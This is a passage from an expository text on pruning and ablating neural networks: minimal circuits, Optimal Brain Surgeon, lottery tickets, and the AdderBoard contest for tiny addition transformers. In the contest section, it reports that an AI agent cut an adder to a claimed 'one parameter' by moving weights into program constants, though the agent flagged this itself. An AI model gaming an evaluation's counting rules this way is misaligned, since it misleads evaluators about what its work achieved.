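| R | 1, 3 |
| S | 2 |
| T | 4 |

An experimenter who tries removing P and Q first can remove both, but then cannot remove R, S or T. One who starts with R, S and T can remove all three and is left with only P and Q.

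Finding the smallest set is much harder in general. In networks like this one, it is the same problem as "set cover", which asks for the fewest groups that together include every item on a list. Any set-cover problem can be written as such a network, with one input for each item and one unit for each group, so a fast method for finding the smallest sufficient set of units would also solve set cover quickly. Set cover is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of its size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Finding the smallest set is this hard even for networks with one hidden layer, but this describes the worst case, and the search may be easy in a particular network.

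Listing every minimal set can take too long simply because there are so many. If a behaviour needs any 20 of 40 interchangeable neurons, there are about 138 billion minimal sets.

Méloux and colleagues, citing a 2024 paper by Adolfi and colleagues, describe listing all the circuits of a complex model as computationally intractable. They note that researchers therefore usually score parts individually to decide which belong in a circuit. This takes much less computation but can miss parts that have a good backup. The trained switches in the sparse models avoid scoring each part alone, but they don't guarantee the smallest circuit, and Gao and colleagues often had to remove leftover nodes by hand.

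### Whether it matters that circuits are not unique

Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic answer that an explanation only has to predict what a network will do or help people control it. If two circuits do this equally well, there is no need to decide which is the real one. The four minimal circuits of the ten-weight network support this view, because they give the same answers on every pair of unequal numbers. Anyone who only wants a working network with fewer weights can use whichever is most convenient.

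Philosophers of science also accept that one phenomenon can have several good explanations, usually because they answer different questions or describe it at different levels of detail. Neither reason applies to the XOR results, because Méloux and colleagues held the question and the type of description fixed. The explanations still disagreed about which steps the network carries out and where.

Such disagreements can even affect predictions. Suppose a researcher found two circuits for closing lists, one that averages the brackets and one that counts them. Both would give correct predictions for short lists, but only the averaging circuit would let the researcher predict that the model fails on long ones. Méloux and colleagues suggest that people who want a single explanation could adopt stricter criteria or require an explanation to pass several complementary tests. Stricter tests can eliminate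 a circuit that works only by coincidence, but they can't reduce the two-path network to one path, because both of its paths are real.

Someone who overlooks an alternative circuit may fail to remove a behaviour. P₁ and P₂ form a minimal sufficient set, but deleting them would achieve nothing because the signal could still take the other path. Deleting P₁ and Q₁ would block both paths, even though those two parts alone could not carry the signal to the output.

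## Removing parts and letting the rest adjust

Every removal so far has left the other weights unchanged. If the other weights can adjust, a part that seemed important can turn out to be almost dispensable, even in a network with only two weights.

### Two inputs that are nearly the same

Suppose a network computes y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with both weights equal to 1, and the correct output is x₁ + x₂. Each input has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.99, so their values are nearly always close. The loss is half the average squared error, which is zero for the intact network.

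Setting w₁ to zero leaves an error of x₁, so the loss rises to ½ × 1 = 0.5. If w₂ can then adjust, its best value is 1.99, because 0.99x₂ is the multiple of x₂ closest to x₁. The error shrinks to x₁ − 0.99x₂, which has a variance of 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, and the loss falls to about 0.01.

Refitting one weight therefore undoes 98% of the damage. The network depended on w₁ mostly because it added two near-copies of the same number, and w₂ was only large enough to supply one of them.

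Similarly, if w₂ is −1 and the right answer is x₁ − x₂, the best new value for w₂ is −0.01, so w₂ has almost no effect.

| Loss | Weights 1 and 1 | Weights 1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Without w₁, w₂ frozen | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Without w₁, w₂ refitted | 0.00995 | 0.00995 |
| Without both | 1.99 | 0.01 |
| Interaction | +0.99 | −0.99 |

The two weights carry nearly the same information in the first network and nearly cancel in the second, like the driver and the brake in the *Space Invaders* network. Removing either weight while freezing the other gives 0.5 in both networks. Refitting the other weight after removing w₁ shows that neither network depends much on w₁.

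### The cost with the other weights frozen

The same comparison is possible in a larger network if its loss is simple enough near the trained weights. Let E(w) be the loss as a function of the list w of all the weights, and let δ be a list of changes to them. For small changes,

E(w + δ) − E(w) ≈ Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ.

Here gᵢ is the slope of the loss along weight i, and Hᵢⱼ is a second derivative, the rate at which that slope changes as weight j changes. These rates form a square matrix, H. If training has reached a minimum, every slope is zero and only the second sum remains.

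Deleting weight i and freezing the rest means that δᵢ = −wᵢ and every other change is zero. The cost is therefore

½ · Hᵢᵢ · wᵢ².

Deleting a small weight can raise the loss more than deleting a large one if the loss curves more steeply along the small weight. In *Optimal Brain Damage*, published around 1990, Le Cun, Denker and Solla used this curvature to estimate how much deleting each weight would change the loss, and so to decide which weights to delete. Zeroing each of the roughly 2,600 weights in their digit-recognition network and measuring the loss again would have been too laborious at the time.

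Deleting two weights together changes the loss by the sum of their separate changes plus Hᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ. This extra term is the interaction I(i, j), measured by the loss, and in the first two-weight network it is 0.99 × 1 × 1 = 0.99. The full matrix for the digit network has about 6.5 million entries, so Le Cun and colleagues calculated only the diagonal entries and treated the rest as zero. This doesn't affect the change in loss for one deletion, but for several deletions it means assuming that no two weights interact.

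### The cost with the other weights refitted

*Second order derivatives for network pruning* (Hassibi and Stork) introduced Optimal Brain Surgeon, which keeps the whole Hessian matrix H and lets the other weights adjust. To remove weight i, it finds the weight change δ that minimizes ½δᵀHδ subject to δᵢ = −wᵢ.

1. Add the condition to the cost with a multiplier λ, which gives ½δᵀHδ + λ(δᵢ + wᵢ).
2. Set the derivative with respect to δ to zero. This gives Hδ = −λeᵢ, where eᵢ has a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere, so δ = −λH⁻¹eᵢ.
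3. Entry i of δ is −λ[H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ and must equal −wᵢ, so λ = wᵢ / [H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ.
4. Put this δ back into the cost. The result is ½λ²[H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ, or

wᵢ² / (2 · [H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ).

The solution also gives the change needed in each remaining weight, so the method can repair the network without further training. In the two-weight example, [H⁻¹]₁₁ is 1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50.25. The increase in loss is 1/(2 × 50.25) = 0.00995, and w₂ should rise by 0.99, as before.

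This cost can never exceed the frozen one. Leaving all the other weights unchanged is one of the options that meet the condition, and its cost is ½Hᵢᵢwᵢ². The cheapest option can't cost more than that, so

wᵢ² / (2 · [H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ) ≤ ½ · Hᵢᵢ · wᵢ².

For a nonzero weight, the two are equal only when Hᵢⱼ is zero for every other weight j, in which case no small change to the other weights can offset any of the loss.

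Suppose a network only adds up weighted inputs, the inputs average zero, and error is squared. If input i is removed and the other weights are refitted, the increase in error is 1 − R² times what it would be with those weights frozen, where R² is the share of input i's variance that the other inputs can predict. With two inputs, refitting avoids 25% of the increase when their correlation is 0.5 and 81% when it is 0.9.

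### When the formulas fail

Both formulas assume that training has reached a minimum and that the loss keeps the same curvature as the weight is moved to zero. The second also needs H to be invertible, so the loss at the minimum must curve upwards in every direction. Hassibi and Stork ensured this by adding a tiny constant to the diagonal of H.

The assumption about curvature can be badly wrong. In the chain of three weights, a slightly larger weight can make up for a slightly smaller one, so the second-order calculation predicts that deleting any weight and refitting the rest won't increase the loss. But deleting a weight sets it to zero, which makes the product zero whatever values the other weights take.

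Le Cun and colleagues checked their predictions on a digit network with 2,578 parameters. The sum of the predicted increases in loss matched the actual increase well until they had deleted about 800 parameters, or 30%. After that, the actual increase was larger than predicted, partly because the interactions between parameters that they had ignored became more important. With retraining, they could delete about 1,500 parameters, or 60%, and the network did almost as well as before on both training images and new ones.

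They also removed a whole layer from an earlier version with 10,000 parameters, which halved its size. The squared error rose tenfold on the training images and by 50% on new ones, yet the network misclassified fewer of the new images.

Hassibi and Stork reported larger reductions in network size on the MONK's problems, three artificial tests based on logical rules. They compared their pruned networks with the best networks from an earlier competition, whose training had already pushed weights towards zero.

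| Problem | Weights in earlier network | Weights after Optimal Brain Surgeon | Accuracy on new examples, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONK 1 | 58 | 14 | 100% |
| MONK 2 | 39 | 15 | 100% |
| MONK 3 | 39 | 4 | 97.2% |

These networks needed no retraining after pruning. The earlier networks therefore had many weights they did not need. The smaller weight counts are only upper limits on how many weights the tasks need, since removing one weight at a time may not produce the smallest network.

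### A deletion that no training can repair

Retraining can also fail when the experimenter deletes the wrong weight. Hassibi and Stork trained a network with two inputs, two hidden units and nine weights, including biases, to compute XOR without error. They then used each of three methods to choose one weight to delete.

Removing the smallest weight, which fed the output unit, left an error that further training could not bring back to zero. Retraining also failed after Optimal Brain Damage removed a weight from the second input to a hidden unit. Optimal Brain Surgeon removed a different weight into that hidden unit and adjusted the other eight, and the network again computed XOR perfectly. In runs from other random starts, the other two methods sometimes chose a good weight to remove, but only Optimal Brain Surgeon always did.

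After the weight that Optimal Brain Damage chose was removed, training the remaining eight provably could not have restored XOR. Without that weight, only one hidden unit receives the second input. As the second input rises, that unit's output either always rises or always falls, whatever the first input is, and so does the network's output. XOR requires the output to rise with the second input when the first is 0 and to fall when the first is 1, which no values of the remaining weights can achieve.

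This deletion therefore shows that the network depends on the weight and can't adjust to losing it. The task still doesn't need nine weights, because Optimal Brain Surgeon produced a version with eight. For the smallest weight, the only evidence is that retraining failed.

Hassibi and Stork concluded that it is "wishful thinking" to expect retraining to correct many bad deletions. Their example supports this for a network with almost no redundancy. In the much larger VGG-19, however, Meyes and colleagues deleted most of a layer's filters and recovered nearly all the accuracy by retraining.

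### Units a network can lose for nothing

Some units are redundant in an exact sense, because a smaller network can compute the same function on every possible input. In 1992, Héctor Sussmann worked out when this happens in networks with one hidden layer whose units apply tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. For one input x, such a network computes

f(x) = d + Σᵢ aᵢ tanh(bᵢx + cᵢ),

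where bᵢ is a unit's incoming weight, cᵢ its bias and aᵢ its outgoing weight. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*, sets out Sussmann's four cases and a way to remove a unit in each.

- If aᵢ = 0, the unit contributes nothing, so it can simply go.
- If bᵢ = 0, the unit outputs a constant. Add aᵢ tanh(cᵢ) to the output bias d, then delete the unit.
- If two units have the same b and c, they are duplicates. Delete one and add its outgoing weight to the other's.
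- If two units have opposite b and opposite c, their outputs are exact negatives of each other. Delete one and subtract its outgoing weight from the other's.

Sussmann proved that if none of these cases applies to a network, no smaller network of the same kind computes the same function. An algorithm that eliminates every such case therefore finds the minimum number of hidden units needed for the function, which Farrugia-Roberts calls the rank. The algorithm takes little more time than sorting the units.

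A made-up network with six units shows how far this can differ from the result of zeroing each unit.

| Unit | b | c | a | Effect of zeroing it | What to do instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | changes f | keep, with a = 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | changes f | merge into unit 1 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.5 | 1 | changes f | merge into unit 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 | changes f | add 3.05 to d |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | none | delete |
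| 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | changes f | keep |

Two units are enough to compute this function, since the first three units combine into 4 tanh(x + 0.5). But removing a single unit changes the function in five of the six cases, so an experimenter who only zeroed units would find one unnecessary unit instead of four.

### Merging a duplicate and zeroing it

In this network, zeroing unit 2 removes 3 tanh(x + 0.5) and leaves only two fifths of the combined signal. Merging unit 2 into unit 1 also removes unit 2 but keeps the whole signal, because unit 1's outgoing weight rises from 2 to 5. Both operations leave five units, but only merging lets the rest of the network adjust.

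Mean replacement would work for unit 4, whose output is constant, but not for unit 2, whose output varies with x.

Duplicates also make the effect of a removal somewhat arbitrary. Units 1 and 2 have outgoing weights of 2 and 3, but any two weights that sum to 5, such as 5 and 0 or −95 and 100, would give exactly the same function. Zeroing unit 1 could therefore do no damage, some damage or a great deal, depending on how the total is split between the two units.

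Farrugia-Roberts (2023) proves in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* that if a network has any exact redundancy, its parameters can move between any two settings that compute the same function without changing the function along the way. If at least half the units are redundant, a path of at most seven straight segments connects any two such settings. The effect of removing a particular unit can change along the path, but the number of units the function requires stays the same.

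According to *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output*, the sum of the outgoing weights is also what matters for duplicate units in deeper networks. But the fourth case depends on a property of tanh that ReLU lacks. In the hand-built ten-weight network, A and B receive exactly opposite sums at the last step, but ReLU turns every negative sum into zero. Neither unit's output is therefore a multiple of the other's, so they can't merge this way.

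Almost no possible weight settings give exact redundancy, though training doesn't choose settings at random. Near-redundancy, as in the example with a correlation of 0.99, seems to describe trained networks more realistically. Farrugia-Roberts therefore also considers the lowest rank a network could reach if each weight and bias could change by up to a small amount ε. A quick method gives an upper limit on this rank, but computing it exactly is NP-hard, as is finding the smallest sufficient set of units.

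Rank concerns one exact function, but a task usually requires only right answers. A network with no redundant units may still be larger than the task requires, because a smaller network might compute a different function that scores just as well.

### Three ways to restart a pruned network

In pruning experiments, researchers delete many parts of a network and then train what is left. The values of the remaining weights at the start of this training determine what the experiment tests.

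| Surviving weights restart from | What the experiment tests |
|---|---|
| their trained values ("fine-tuning") | whether this network can adjust to the loss |
| their values before training | whether the smaller network can learn the task from that start |
| new random values | whether it can learn the task from an ordinary start |

If any of the three matches the original network, a smaller network can do the task, but only the first tests whether the trained network itself can adjust.

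*The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) is a well-known example of removing parts of a network and retraining the rest. Frankle and Carbin trained a network with 266,000 weights to recognise handwritten digits, deleted about a fifth of the weights, choosing the smallest in each layer, and reset the others to their exact starting values. They then retrained the network and repeated the cycle many times.

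With 21.1% of the weights left, the network reached its lowest loss on held-out images 38% sooner than the full network. With 13.5% left, its accuracy on new images was more than 0.3 percentage points higher than the full network's. Its accuracy fell back to the full network's level only when 3.6% of the weights, or about 9,600, were left. The full network was therefore at least 28 times as large as the task required.

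The same small networks did worse when trained from new random values. Their accuracy began to fall below the original network's with 21.1% of the weights left, compared with 2.9% when they kept their own starting values. Frankle and Carbin inferred that a large network contains small ones whose starting values happen to suit training, which they called "winning tickets". They suggested that large networks are easier to train because they contain more winning tickets, but did not test this.

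The size of a winning ticket is another upper limit on the network size a task needs. Pruning produces only networks that fit inside the original, so it can't produce a redesign, such as an adder that uses one matrix in three places.

### Whether the surviving values matter

In the same year, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*. They compared fine-tuning a pruned network with training the same pruned network from new random values. They gave the fresh networks more passes through the data, up to the amount of computation used to train the full network. The table shows the percentage of photographs each network classified correctly. CIFAR-10 has small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet is a much larger collection.

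| Network and photographs | Removed | Intact | Fine-tuned | New random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | whole filters | 93.63 | 93.41 | 93.78 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | whole filters | 93.14 | 92.67 | 93.05 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 95% of weights | 93.50 | 93.34 | 93.63 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 95% of weights | 95.24 | 94.19 | 93.44 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 60% of weights | 76.15 | 76.09 | 74.91 |

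When pruning removed whole filters, networks with the same pruned architecture trained from scratch did about as well as the fine-tuned ones, and usually better. Keeping the "important" weights therefore gave no particular benefit, but the choice of how many filters to leave in each layer sometimes did. In VGG networks, architectures found by an automatic pruning method matched the accuracy of evenly thinned networks while using a fifth as many parameters. In ResNets and DenseNets, pruning often had no such advantage over even thinning.

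The last two rows are exceptions. When the deletions left scattered individual weights, training from scratch did worse if very few weights remained or if the dataset was ImageNet. In those networks, the trained values evidently held something that training from scratch did not recover in the time allowed.

Liu and colleagues traced their disagreement with the lottery ticket results to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. They removed 80% of VGG-16's weights and trained the remaining ones from either their original starting values or new ones. At a learning rate of 0.01, accuracy was 92.75% with the original values and 92.07% with the new ones. At the more usual rate of 0.1, both networks were more accurate and nearly equal, at 93.74% and 93.72%.

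Frankle and Carbin also found no winning tickets in VGG-19 at the higher learning rate, unless they started with a very small rate and raised it gradually. They could then remove up to 98.5% of the weights without falling below the original accuracy, while pruned networks with new random starting values did much worse. They proposed that starting values matter only after pruning has removed most of the excess weights. This fits both sets of results reasonably well, but it doesn't explain why the learning rate has such a strong effect.

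### What recent work adds

Later studies narrowed the original claim. Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization* that resetting weights to their initial values works for very small networks, but moderately large ones must be reset to their values from slightly later in training. They also offer a reason, based on their own experiments, why the pattern of surviving connections, called the mask, usually fails with a new random start.

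Swapping two hidden units, along with all their weights, doesn't change what a network computes. Two networks from different random starts can therefore learn similar solutions with the units in a different order. The connections that a mask keeps for unit 7 in the first network may be the ones it should keep for unit 12 in the second, so using the mask unchanged would delete connections that the second network needs.

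Adnan and colleagues trained two networks in full, paired up units with similar activity, and rearranged the first network's pruning mask to match the second. They then applied the rearranged mask to an early checkpoint of the second network and continued training. In ResNet-20 networks with 80% to 97% of the weights removed, the rearranged mask did better than the original at every width they tried, and its advantage grew as they removed more weights. Neither the rearranged mask nor an ordinary lottery ticket did well when training started from completely untrained weights.

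The poor results from new random values may therefore be partly due to mismatched masks, not only unlucky starting weights. Because the method requires training two large networks first, it is not a quicker way to get a small one.

*Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (Bebchuk and Shavit, 2026) examines networks small enough to interpret, mostly with 16 or 32 hidden neurons. Their task was to output "yes" when all four inputs in at least one of several groups were on. In one run, the researchers kept the largest 25% of the hidden layer's weights.

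| State of the network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All weights, trained | 97.8% |
| Largest 25%, at their trained values | 72.5% |
| The same 25%, back at their starting values | 85.6% |
| The same 25%, retrained from there | 96.3% |

Deleting 75% of the weights lowered accuracy by 25.3 points with the other weights frozen and by 1.5 points after retraining. The network was also more accurate with the remaining weights at their untrained values than at their trained ones, because training had adjusted them to work with the deleted weights. A network's accuracy straight after pruning can therefore be a poor guide to how well the remaining weights can learn.

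Bebchuk and Shavit also saw how the network recovered. A neuron detects a group if its weights on all four of the group's inputs are positive, after allowing for an earlier layer that mixes the inputs. The mask tended to preserve places where the starting weights were already close to such a pattern. Retraining then completed the patterns, but often on different neurons than in the original network. In this run, one pattern moved from a neuron that carried three others to a neuron that carried fewer.

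The pruned network had therefore not simply switched to an existing backup. Bebchuk and Shavit limit their account to small networks that compute Boolean formulas, and it is still unknown whether larger networks recover in the same way.

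## How small a network can do the task

Pruning can only find networks that fit inside the one it starts from. Another way to find out how many parameters a task needs is to design a network from scratch and make it as small as possible. Since early 2026, dozens of people have tried this for adding two 10-digit numbers.

### The AdderBoard contest

Dimitris Papailiopoulos asked two AI coding agents to each train the smallest transformer that could do such additions with at least 99% accuracy. Claude Code produced one with 6,080 parameters and Codex one with 1,644. He then turned the challenge into a public leaderboard, AdderBoard, which had 40 entries by April 2026.

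An entry must contain at least one attention layer and write the sum one digit at a time, reading back each digit before it writes the next. The program that runs the network must work for other tasks with different weights, so that the program can't do the addition itself. The test uses 10,000 random pairs of numbers that were not used in training. A parameter counts once, even if the network uses it in several places. Learned values that mark positions in the text count, but fixed ones, such as a table of sines and cosines, do not.

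AdderBoard lists trained and hand-coded entries separately. A general-purpose training method finds the weights of a trained entry from examples, while the designer chooses the weights of a hand-coded entry. A hand-coded entry therefore proves that a network of that size can add, but not that training would find those weights.

| Date | Fewest parameters, trained | Fewest parameters, hand-coded |
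|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 6,080, then 1,644 | |
| March 2026 | 57 (MicroAdder) | |
| April 2026, on the leaderboard | 62 | 10 |
| October 2026 | | 5 |

The trained figure seems to go up in April only because the leaderboard still had an older version of MicroAdder, with 67 parameters.

Early on, several participants saw accuracy drop sharply once their networks had fewer than about 800 parameters. The drop reflected the designs people were using at the time rather than the minimum size the task requires. The 62-parameter network gets every test sum right, while the 1,644-parameter network scored 99.04%.

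### Addition with five parameters

The smallest of these designs comes from *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026). An AI research agent worked it out from the contest rules in eight minutes and chose the weights itself instead of training them. Ganesan has submitted the design to the leaderboard and reports that it passes AdderBoard's test, adding all 10,000 random pairs and ten special cases correctly.

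The network writes the sum from right to left. One attention head reads the two digits at the current place. Another works out whether there is a carry from the place before. Let s be the sum of the two digits there, o the digit that the network wrote for that place, c the carry that came in and c′ the carry that goes out. By the ordinary rules of addition,

s + c = o + 10c′, so s − o = 10c′ − c.

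The difference s − o is therefore 9 or 10 if there is a carry, and 0 or −1 if there isn't. After 7 + 5, for example, the network has written a 2, and 12 − 2 = 10. A single threshold between 0 and 9 can separate the two cases, so the network never needs digits from further back.

The network represents the ten digits as directions around a circle, 36 degrees apart. To choose the next digit, it adds the angles for the two current digits and the carry, then picks the digit at the resulting angle. Because 12 and 2 point in the same direction, the network needs no extra calculation to drop the ten.

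The five parameters are the angle between neighbouring digits, the sharpness of the attention, the threshold for a carry, the sharpness of that threshold, and a factor of 2. Attention averages the two digits, so the network multiplies by 2 to get their sum.

Ganesan's formulas imply that this network can't lose any of the five. If the sharpness of the threshold is zero, for example, the carry is always one half, so the angle falls exactly between two digits and their scores tie at every place. If the factor of 2 is zero, the network ignores the current digits and writes only the carry. These effects are calculated from the formulas, not measured. But as with the chain of three weights, the task may not require all five, so five is only an upper limit on the number that addition needs.

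### Taking MicroAdder apart

*MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026), which lists the AI model Claude as co-author, describes the best-documented trained adder. On the project's code page, where Zarechnev uses the name evindor, the paper carries a warning that it is "a weekend project". Its main result is easy to check because anyone can download the network and run the leaderboard's test on it.

At each position in the text, MicroAdder keeps a list of five numbers, two for the digit and three for the position. Its one attention head compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each earlier position. It then adds up "values" from those positions, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query more closely, and the result passes through two ordinary units.

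Zarechnev started from another participant's 242-parameter design and cut it to 57 parameters in twelve steps, training a new network at each step and checking that it got every sum right.

| Step | Parameters after it | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 226 | a formula replaces learned values for positions |
| 2 | 214 | two thin matrices replace the attention output matrix |
| 3 | 203 | a simpler correction for positions; values for the end marker fixed |
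| 4 | 187 | queries and keys share a matrix |
| 5 | 170 | two numbers describe a digit instead of three |
| 6 | 133 | lists of five numbers instead of six; one attention head instead of two; a formula for the digits |
| 7 | 100 | an even simpler attention output; no biases |
| 8 | 78 | shared normalisation weights; values and final output share a matrix |
| 9 | 75 | position values for the plus sign and end marker fixed at zero |
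| 10 | 74 | the digits lie on a circle instead of an ellipse |
| 11 | 67 | position formula fixed completely; shorter queries and keys |
| 12 | 57 | one matrix does three jobs |

Ablation could have revealed only a few of these savings. One came from the 74-parameter version, where a row of the query and key matrix was almost entirely zeros. Setting the whole row to zero would presumably have done no harm, and removing it saved three parameters.

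Many of the other 182 came from replacing parts that the network used with cheaper ones. A table of two numbers for each of the ten digits has 20 parameters, for example. MicroAdder calculates the same kind of table from three, by placing digit d at

(A cos(start + d × stride), A sin(start + d × stride)).

In the finished network, the digits are 7.7 degrees apart along an arc. Removing entries from the 20-number table one at a time would not have suggested the formula, because the network needs to tell all ten digits apart.

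The last step saved ten parameters by using one 2-by-5 matrix for a third calculation. The matrix turns the two numbers for a digit into the values that attention carries. It also converts the final list of five numbers back into two, which the network compares with each digit's place on the arc to score the ten possible answers. Finally, it adds the outputs of the two ordinary units to the list. Changing any of its ten entries therefore affects all three calculations.

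Comparing the weights of a trained network was a poor guide to which matrices could be shared. An earlier version had separate matrices for the attention values and the final output, and their cosine similarity was −0.30, where 1 means the matrices point in the same direction. Zarechnev expected sharing to fail, but a network trained with a shared matrix from the start learned a different solution that worked.

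### Constraints that failed and then worked

Several of the changes that made MicroAdder smaller had failed when Zarechnev tried them in a larger version.

| Change | 170-parameter version | 74 parameters and below |
|---|---|---|
| One set of normalisation weights for all three places that use them | failed (61.5%) | works |
| Simplest possible attention output | failed (0.08%) | works |
| No biases in the block of ordinary units | training needed the biases | works |
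| One matrix for values and final output | failed (94% error) | works |

These are ablations in the machine-learning sense, since Zarechnev trained each altered design from scratch. An adder with far fewer than 170 parameters needed neither biases nor three separate sets of normalisation weights, though someone who had stopped at 170 could reasonably have concluded that addition requires both.

The reason the results changed is less clear. Zarechnev attributes the change to scale, and some evidence supports this. With lists of six numbers, the three sets of normalisation weights diverged, but with lists of five they converged to the same values. However, the smaller versions also had one attention head instead of two, and the training method improved as the work went on.

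Some of the failures may also have been bad luck. Before the improvement in training, only about one in ten random starts succeeded with 75 parameters. If the odds were similar for the larger version, a design that could work would still fail all three attempts about 73% of the time.

The same doubt applies to the number of ordinary units. MicroAdder has two, and with one it got about 60% of the output symbols right. Zarechnev concludes that detecting carries "genuinely requires two hidden dimensions". The 60% figure does suggest that carries were the problem. On random numbers, a network that added each pair of digits correctly but ignored every carry would get 55% of the digits right, or 59% of all symbols if the end marker counts.

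But this only shows that training failed to find a one-unit solution within this design. MicroAdder may need two units, but addition itself does not. The five-parameter network detects carries with a single threshold because it compares the previous digits with the digit it has just written. Zarechnev's paper at one point rules out passing carries along through written digits in a one-layer network, but later describes the 57-parameter version as having learned a mechanism of this kind.

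### How the pass mark changes the task

A network can reach the 99% pass mark without handling every carry. *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition* (Ziming Liu, February 2026) sketches an adder that reads only three places at a time, the current one and the two to its right. It misses a carry only when the digits at each of those two places add up to 9 and a carry reaches them from further right. Liu put its accuracy at 99.5% and admitted that this was a way of hacking the target.

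However, that figure seems to be the accuracy for a single digit, and a sum has up to eleven digits. The table shows how often the whole answer would be right for random 10-digit numbers if the network assumes that no carry arrives from beyond the places it reads. These percentages are calculated from the probabilities of each carry.

| Places read to the right of the current one | Whole sums right |
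|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 64.9% |
| 2 | 96.4% |
| 3 | 99.7% |

Liu's sketch would therefore fail the test, but it would pass if it read one more place. Even then, it would get 9,999,999,999 + 1 wrong. The number of parameters needed for addition thus depends on whether the task is to add any two numbers or to be right on 99% of random pairs.

The minimum size also depends on the kind of network. Liu estimates that a recurrent network could probably add with fewer than ten parameters, because it can store the carry from one step to the next. The networks in Liu's experiments use short filters instead of attention, so they would not qualify for AdderBoard either.

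### What counts as a parameter

On AdderBoard, MicroAdder's shared matrix counts as ten parameters in total for its three jobs. The network's shared parts include the normalisation weights, the query and key matrix and the digit formula. If each use of a shared part had its own copy, the network would have 102 parameters instead of 57 but would compute exactly the same thing.

The investment firm Paradigm runs a rival contest with the same task and pass mark. According to Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition*, shared weights also count once there, but frozen parameters and most other numbers the model stores are included in the count. A fixed table of three values for each of ten digit positions adds nothing to the count on AdderBoard but could add 30 parameters under Paradigm's rules. Calculating those values in the program as needed might keep them out of the count.

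A network's parameter count depends on the counting rule. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* gives several possible counts for its 36-parameter hand-coded adder. The total is 95 if every nonzero number in the matrices counts, 36 without the entries of identity matrices, which pass a signal on unchanged, and 28 if one set of numbers is used twice. Counting only distinct numbers, and leaving out regular sequences that the program can generate, would make the total "almost arbitrarily small".

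*TinyAdder* is a hand-made network whose weights are built from only nine distinct numbers. Its designer admits to "pushing the rules".

These counting conventions also determine whether ablation makes a network smaller. The 36-parameter adder's count excludes zeros, so setting a weight to zero without doing harm lowers the count by one. Under Paradigm's rules, a zero stored in a matrix still counts. In *TinyAdder*, zeroing a weight doesn't lower the count if another weight uses the same number.

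Numerical precision can also substitute for parameters. The 36-parameter adder keeps the running total in a single number, which needs at least 11 decimal digits of precision. The 32-bit numbers that most networks use hold only about seven digits, so the adder needs 64-bit numbers. A network limited to 32 bits would have to spread the total over several numbers or work digit by digit.

The rules can also fail outright, as they did when Ganesan ran the AI agent again. Within two and a half minutes, it produced an adder with "one parameter" by turning four of the five weights into constants in the program. The new version did the same calculations as the old one. The agent warned that a reviewer might regard the constants as hidden weights, and a stricter count that included them brought the total back to five.

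Ganesan's test also replaced all the counted weights with random ones to confirm that the network depended on them, and accuracy fell to zero. This check can detect a program that does the adding itself, but it wouldn't reveal the four constants, because randomising the one remaining parameter should break the network too.

### What training finds

Zarechnev compares the 57 parameters of MicroAdder with the 36 to 40 of three hand-coded adders and calls the latter figure the "representational floor". On this view, a trained network needs about 1.43 times as many parameters as the task requires, because the solution isn't known in advance. Smaller adders soon appeared, however. The ratio is 5.7 when MicroAdder is compared with the ten-parameter adder and 11.4 when it is compared with the five-parameter one. Because the ratio compares the best results so far in two contests, it can't measure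 how many extra parameters training requires.

Hand-coded networks aren't always smaller than trained ones. Of the 21 hand-coded adders on the leaderboard in April 2026, 12 had more parameters than the smallest trained adder.

Even so, ordinary training seems unable to find some solutions. The designer of the 36-parameter adder doubts that a transformer could learn it, because its very large scores would probably make training unstable and almost nobody trains with 64-bit numbers. Liu estimates that about ten parameters should be enough for the adder with short filters, but the network that learned the task had 181. Its filter has to weight neighbouring places in the ratio 1 : 10 : 100, which is hard to learn. ReLU units can also "die" and output zero on every input, and training then stops changing their weights.

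The result of training also depends heavily on the examples. Long chains of carries are rare when random numbers are added, so random training examples include few of the hardest cases. Zarechnev made 80% of the early examples heavy in carries and then gradually reduced that share to zero. With this schedule, all three random starts of the 74-parameter version succeeded, compared with about one in ten for the 75-parameter version without it. Three successes in a row would be very unlikely if the success rate were still one in ten, but they don't establish that every start would work. For the 57-parameter version, Zarechnev gives only one random start known to succeed.

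How long training runs can matter just as much. MicroAdder gets almost no complete sums right for tens of thousands of training steps, then improves suddenly, an effect known as grokking. In the 57-parameter version this happened at about step 44,000 of 60,000, so stopping at step 40,000 would have led to the wrong conclusion that 57 parameters were too few.

### A hand-built network with more units

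ARC's *AlgZoo* includes an example in which the hand-built network is larger than the trained one. The network with 432 weights has 16 hidden units, and its task is to find the position of the second-largest of ten numbers.

| | Trained | Built by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | 16 | 22 |
| Weights, including zeros | 432 | 726 |
| Accuracy | 95.3% | 99% |

For a list of n numbers, a network with d units has d input weights, d² recurrent weights and n × d output weights. With 22 units and a list of 10 numbers, that makes 22 + 484 + 220 = 726 weights.

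ARC got the idea for the hand-built network by studying part of the trained one. Two of the trained units, numbered 2 and 4, keep track of the largest number so far. When a number x arrives, their new values are approximately

u₂ ← u₂ + u₄ and u₄ ← ReLU(x − u₂ − u₄),

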